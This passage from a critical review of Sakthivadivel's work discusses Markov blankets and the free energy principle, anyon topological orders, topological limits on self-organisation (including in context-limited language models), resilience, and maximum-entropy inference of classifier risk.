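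Sakthivadivel writes in the abstract that the paper proves Friston's conjecture, but more accurately describes the result in the introduction as a proof of a weakened version. The original conjecture holds only in the limit of infinitely many variables, and only for systems that meet the assumptions, which Sakthivadivel acknowledges are a narrower class than physical systems in general.

Numerical work from the same summer suggests that such assumptions are needed. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), by Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues including Heins and Buckley, studied a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, which are simple models of chaos, and a non-equilibrium version of the Ising magnet. Sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either. Sakthivadivel took the result as support, arguing that it showed weakened blankets appearing in practice.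 But a pair of Lorenz systems has only six variables, so it cannot settle a conjecture about very large systems.

Other critics had pointed out that some boundaries change over time. A flame turns its fuel into gas so quickly that no fixed set of states separates it from the air. Sakthivadivel replied that a flame can still be defined by constraints, such as a temperature above the ignition point and a steady supply of oxygen, and conjectured that letting the constraints change over time would solve the problem. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) later took a more practical approach, describing algorithms that label each part of a system as internal, external or blanket and let the labels change, though a part cannot switch directly from internal to external. The number of possible blankets grows too quickly with the size of the system to check them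 all, so the method first looks for a simpler description with a blanket built in. It can therefore find useful boundaries, but finding one is not evidence that blankets are common.

### Maps, territories and tests

The philosopher Mel Andrews raised a different objection, warning against reification, the mistake of treating features of a model as features of the thing it describes. For example, even if a physicist can describe a stone as if it were making inferences, the stone may not be making any.

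Sakthivadivel largely agreed. Physicists describe vibrations in a crystal as particles called phonons because the mathematics works, and Sakthivadivel sees the language of inference in the free energy principle the same way. The maximum entropy version makes this clearer because an observer outside the system infers what the system is likely to do, whether or not it has beliefs of its own.

This is a good answer, though Sakthivadivel did not always keep to it. In a worked example, Sakthivadivel suggests that talk of a tree branch modelling the wind may be "pure metaphor", but a few pages later asks whether quantum particles infer their classical paths and answers that "they do", in the sense of encoding such a path in their own motion.

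In August 2022 Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston answered the charge more aggressively, arguing that using the difference between map and territory against the principle was itself a fallacy, and that the principle was the ideal model for generic systems in statistical physics. The more modest paper on generative models that replaced this reply in 2024 presents the principle as a method for modelling coupled systems and says that an object can conform to it without literally performing inference.

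The modest reading makes it harder to answer another objection, that no observation could prove the principle false. Sakthivadivel was open about the tautology at its centre, that things which exist, exist. According to one of the paper's propositions, any system with a steady state has some sort of Markov blanket if one counts enough hidden variables as part of it, though the paper calls such blankets uninteresting. Another result is that maximum entropy can approximate any process arbitrarily closely, given sufficiently detailed constraints. If measurements of the system in the Gaussian illustration included too many extreme values, a modeller would replace x² with a different function and keep Jaynes's rule.

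Sakthivadivel's defence is that principles are not something one tests. In *A Working Definition of Bayesian Mechanics (Bayesian Mechanics II)* (2022), they wrote that Bayesian mechanics follows from minimising surprisal just as classical mechanics follows from its own principle. Physicists test the particular laws of motion they derive by combining the principle of least action with a description of a system, rather than testing the principle directly.

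The comparison is fair up to a point, and it means that the evidence has to come from particular models. Least action became accepted because it organised laws that made precise predictions that could have failed. The worked example recovers motions that Newton's laws had already predicted, and Sakthivadivel wrote that the principle, in the form given there, "has nothing special to say about any particular system being modelled".

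## Topology, statistics and the post at the CUNY Graduate Center

Sakthivadivel had ties to CUNY before the VERSES post ended in November 2025. They acknowledged support from the Graduate Center's Einstein Chair programme in a July 2024 preprint, and from both the programme and VERSES in 2025. As of June 2026, they held the visiting faculty post under the chair and listed three students.

Dennis Sullivan holds the Einstein Chair and specialises in topology, geometry, dynamical systems, quantum theory and fluid dynamics. CUNY appointed him in 1981, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dennis Parnell Sullivan*. He runs a seminar on how topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, relates to quantum field theory. In January 2023, a three-day conference at the Graduate Center marked four decades of the Einstein Chair seminar.

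That setting fits the interests Sakthivadivel describes on the June 2026 page. They list topology first and give their primary research programme as non-equilibrium statistical field theory, together with probability in infinitely many dimensions. A field has a value at every point in space, so a random field has infinitely many variables. The page does not mention Bayesian mechanics.

In a longer research statement on the same website, Sakthivadivel's long-term goal is instead a set of axioms for complex systems, from which one could prove where their complexity comes from. Sakthivadivel lists Bayesian mechanics among their "lower-level" interests, but calls Friston's principle a good scaffold for a mathematical theory of complexity. The statement calls a 2022 paper recent, so it is probably the older of the two, and the difference in emphasis probably reflects a shift in focus. Any shift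 is only partial, since three of the four papers below still use free energy or maximum entropy.

### Surgery on spaces and walls between phases

*From bordisms of three-manifolds to domain walls between topological orders* (Liu and Sakthivadivel, 2024) links the geometry of three-dimensional spaces to unusual phases of matter called topological orders. In two-dimensional samples, these phases host particle-like excitations called anyons. Moving one anyon around another multiplies the quantum state by a number that depends on which anyons they are. Swapping two identical bosons multiplies the state by 1, and swapping two identical fermions multiplies it by −1, but swapping two identical anyons can multiply it by other numbers. The paper covers the abelian case, in which the types of any two anyons determine the type they fuse into.

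A three-manifold is a space that looks like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point but may close up on itself, as the surface of a ball does in two dimensions. Some three-manifolds contain loops that are not the edge of any surface, although the same loop traced several times is. Liu and Sakthivadivel treat these loops as anyons. To compare loops a and b, one traces a repeatedly, r times in all, until it bounds a surface, counts how often b crosses that surface, and divides by r. Calling the result L(a,b), the state is multiplied by

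e^(2πi L(a,b))

when one anyon circles the other. Extra information called a spin structure determines what happens when two identical anyons swap places. In the simplest example, there is one kind of non-trivial loop, and it bounds a surface when traced twice. L is then 1/2, so a full circle multiplies the state by −1. With the spin structure used in the paper, a swap multiplies it by i, which is halfway between a boson and a fermion.

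Topologists build three-manifolds by surgery, which means cutting out a solid ring around a loop and gluing it back differently. In the early 1960s Raymond Lickorish and Andrew Wallace showed that surgery on linked loops in a three-dimensional sphere can produce every closed, connected, orientable three-manifold. The instructions for a surgery include a table of whole numbers recording how the loops twist and link. Physicists use the same kind of table to specify Chern–Simons theories, a standard way of constructing abelian topological orders. Since every such table describes some set of linked loops, every topological order of the kind the paper studies comes from some three-manifold.

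Surgery also has a physical counterpart in anyon condensation, where an anyon that behaves like a boson merges with the vacuum, and any anyon that changes the state by circling that boson is removed. The toric code, a model from quantum error correction, has four anyons: the vacuum, e, m, and a combination of e and m. Condensing e merges it with the vacuum and removes the other two, leaving only the vacuum. Liu and Sakthivadivel proved that surgery along the loop for a boson has the same effect on the anyons as condensing the boson.

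They then considered bordisms, which join two spaces through a space one dimension higher, as a tube joins two circles. They used a four-dimensional bordism between two three-manifolds, and a way of measuring distances on it, to construct a domain wall, the interface between the phases corresponding to the two manifolds.

The match is incomplete, because gluing two bordisms end to end does not always give the same wall as bringing their walls together. The authors point to a counterexample and planned a later paper that would avoid the problem in a different class of theories. They also leave out non-abelian phases, in which fusing two anyons can have several outcomes. The results are theorems about idealised phases and make no prediction about a particular material. The most recent entry in Sakthivadivel's *Blog Posts* offers some geometric intuition for the results.

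### Which networks can stay ordered

In *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems*, Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin (2025) asked which networks of interacting parts can hold a pattern over long distances. The parts could be spins in a magnet, cells in a tissue or words in a text, as long as each interacts only with others inside a limited window.

Their method extends an argument by the physicists Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz. It starts with a perfectly ordered system and adds a domain wall, which here means a boundary between regions that follow different patterns. The free energy changes by

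ΔF = ΔE − TΔS

where ΔE is the energy cost of the wall, T is the temperature, and ΔS is the gain in entropy from the many places the wall could be. If ΔF is negative, walls form readily and the order does not last.

In a one-dimensional chain, a wall is a single break. It disturbs no more than ω windows, where ω is the length of a window, so its cost has a fixed ceiling however long the chain is. The number of possible breaks has no ceiling. For a chain of L units with m stored patterns,

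ΔF ≤ ωE_max − T ln[(m − 1)(L − 1)]

where E_max is the highest energy a window can have. If there are two patterns and the ceiling ωE_max is ten times T, breaks are bound to be favourable once the chain is longer than about 22,000 units.

On a two-dimensional grid, by contrast, the energy and entropy of a wall both grow in proportion to its length, so at low enough temperatures the energy outweighs the entropy and order survives. Sacco and colleagues argue that whether order can survive depends only on the shape of the network, not on the number of patterns or the size of the window. One can therefore study a simple Ising magnet to learn whether a more complicated system on the same network can stay ordered. Their proof wrongly treats the difference between two energies as zero when they grow at the same rate, but their test for order needs only the growth rates.

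An autoregressive language model generates text by predicting each token, a word or part of a word, from earlier ones. If it uses only the last ω tokens, its output is a chain in which each token's surprisal serves as the energy. The theorem then implies that the model cannot maintain a single pattern indefinitely. In January 2025 the authors concluded that this explained why language models had difficulty staying consistent beyond their context windows, while cells could organise whole bodies.

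The theorem does not support such a strong conclusion, because it covers only what happens eventually. In the example above, doubling the window doubles the ceiling and raises the length at which the bound guarantees breaks from about 22,000 units to about 485 million. The size of the window can greatly affect how soon order fails, but not whether it eventually does.

The theorem also covers only models that draw solely on their own recent output. The paper suggests that interacting with an environment could help a system stay coherent, and it mentions stigmergy, in which organisms leave traces that guide later behaviour, as ants do with scent trails. An AI agent that keeps notes in files does something similar, so the theorem does not apply to it.

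Living things also have a hierarchical structure, which the authors model with cliques, groups in which every member interacts with every other. At suitable temperatures each clique stays uniform inside while whole cliques flip, much as an organ consists of similar tissue but differs from other organs. The authors find that such temperatures exist if

ℓ/r > nⁿ/e

where ℓ is the number of cliques, r is the number that flip, and n is the size of the largest. For cliques of three, a ratio of ten is enough. For cliques of ten, the ratio has to be about 3.7 billion, which would make the result nearly useless for tissues.

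The condition is so severe because the paper calculates the energy of a flipped spin as if the spin disagreed with only one neighbour, when in a clique it disagrees with all n − 1. Counting every disagreement reduces the ratio for cliques of ten to about five. Hierarchical order should therefore be easier to achieve than the paper suggests, at least in magnets. The comparison with organs remains an analogy, since the paper presents no measurements of cells.

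### Keeping an identity while changing

*Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, 2025) also involves hierarchy. It is about how something can change and still be the same thing, and it distinguishes three meanings of resilience: inertia (resisting change), elasticity (returning to a previous state) and plasticity (finding a new stable state when conditions change).

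They model inertia with noisy motion around a typical path. The probability of any other path is roughly proportional to

e^(−κA)

where A measures the path's total squared departure from the flow, and κ is the precision, which is high when there is little noise. Compared with the typical path, a path with A = 1 has a weight of 0.37 when κ is 1 and about 0.00005 when κ is 10. If these probabilities are a system's beliefs about itself, high precision corresponds to an identity that hardly changes.

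Albarracin and Sakthivadivel then argue that minimising free energy increases precision, because it reduces the surprisal κA. This does not follow, because a system can reduce κA by staying closer to its path without changing κ, and for a given departure from the path, a higher κ increases the surprisal.

In their account, plasticity begins when a system's surroundings have changed too much for it to go on as before. The change can be sudden, as when an Ising magnet warms past its critical temperature, with a heat bath as the Markov blanket between the metal and its environment. It can also be gradual if the free energy landscape is flat, since nothing holds the system firmly in one state. For Gaussian beliefs, the curvature of the landscape is proportional to precision, so a system becomes more plastic by losing some inertia.

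The authors conjecture that hierarchies let complex organisms protect their higher-level processes while lower-level parts absorb the damage. Suppose that h units all represent the same thing and a higher-level process depends only on their average. They estimate that the probability that the average is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−hε²). When ε is 0.3, that is 41% for ten units but about 0.01% for a hundred, so a large group can lose a few members with little effect. The estimate assumes that the units vary independently, so it does not cover damage that strikes them all together.

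The paper also draws on psychology, including evidence that people who see themselves in several distinct roles tend to cope better with stress. These findings fit the theory, but the authors do not derive them from the equations, and they call the framework a sketch.

### Maximum entropy and the risk of error

In *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences*, Sakthivadivel (2025) returned to Jaynes's principle as a question in statistics. A classifier predicts a label from an observation, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather. A loss function scores each error, and the risk is the average loss. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible risk. If the loss is the squared error, this classifier predicts the average label for each observation.

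Sakthivadivel turned the problem around, asking what someone who knows a classifier's prediction and its average loss should believe about the true label. The maximum entropy answer is

p(y) ∝ q(y) e^(−λL(h,y))

where y is a possible label, q is a starting distribution and h is the prediction. It has the same form as the constrained distribution in Bayesian mechanics, with the loss L in place of the cost J.

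The justification comes from large deviations theory, which describes how quickly unlikely results become rarer as data accumulate. If samples come from a distribution P, the chance that n of them look like a different distribution μ shrinks roughly as

e^(−nD(μ‖P))

where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far μ is from P. For a fair coin that lands heads 60% of the time, D is about 0.02. The expression is then about 0.13 for 100 tosses and two billionths for 1,000. Among the distributions that fit the known average loss, the one closest to P therefore comes to dominate.

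According to the main theorem, this way of inferring distributions is optimal in the limit of infinitely many samples if and only if relative entropy is the measure of error between them. The "only if" part is less secure. Sakthivadivel finds a measure that is smallest at the maximum entropy distribution and says it is the only one, but the squared distance from that distribution is also smallest there. John Shore and Rodney Johnson (1980), whom the paper cites, provide better support by deriving the entropy rule from axioms for consistent inference.

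Another theorem relates the average loss to the correlation r between observations and labels. In the simplest case, the loss is proportional to 1 − r². Someone who assumed a correlation of 0.9 when there was none would expect about a fifth of the true loss. Sakthivadivel therefore warns against assumptions that the data do not support, since they can make a classifier look better than it is. Real correlations also reduce the loss, so a low expected loss does not by itself justify the assumptions behind it.

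Sakthivadivel also allows for uncertainty about the average loss by applying maximum entropy first to its possible values and then to the distribution of labels. In the paper's example, a candidate distribution gets less weight if it is far from the reference distribution or if the average loss it predicts is far from the measured one. Sakthivadivel cautions that even an optimal rule can give a poor inference if the constraints contain too little information. Bayesian mechanics has the same weakness, because its predictions depend on choosing the right constraint.

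This preprint, dated 18 September 2025, is the newest on Sakthivadivel's public list. As of May 2026, Sakthivadivel's list of talks began with *Variational inference and dissipative adaptation*, a keynote at a complex systems society meeting. Dissipative adaptation is the process by which a system organises itself to absorb and dissipate energy from an outside source. The entry is undated, so the talk may have come before or after Sakthivadivel left VERSES.
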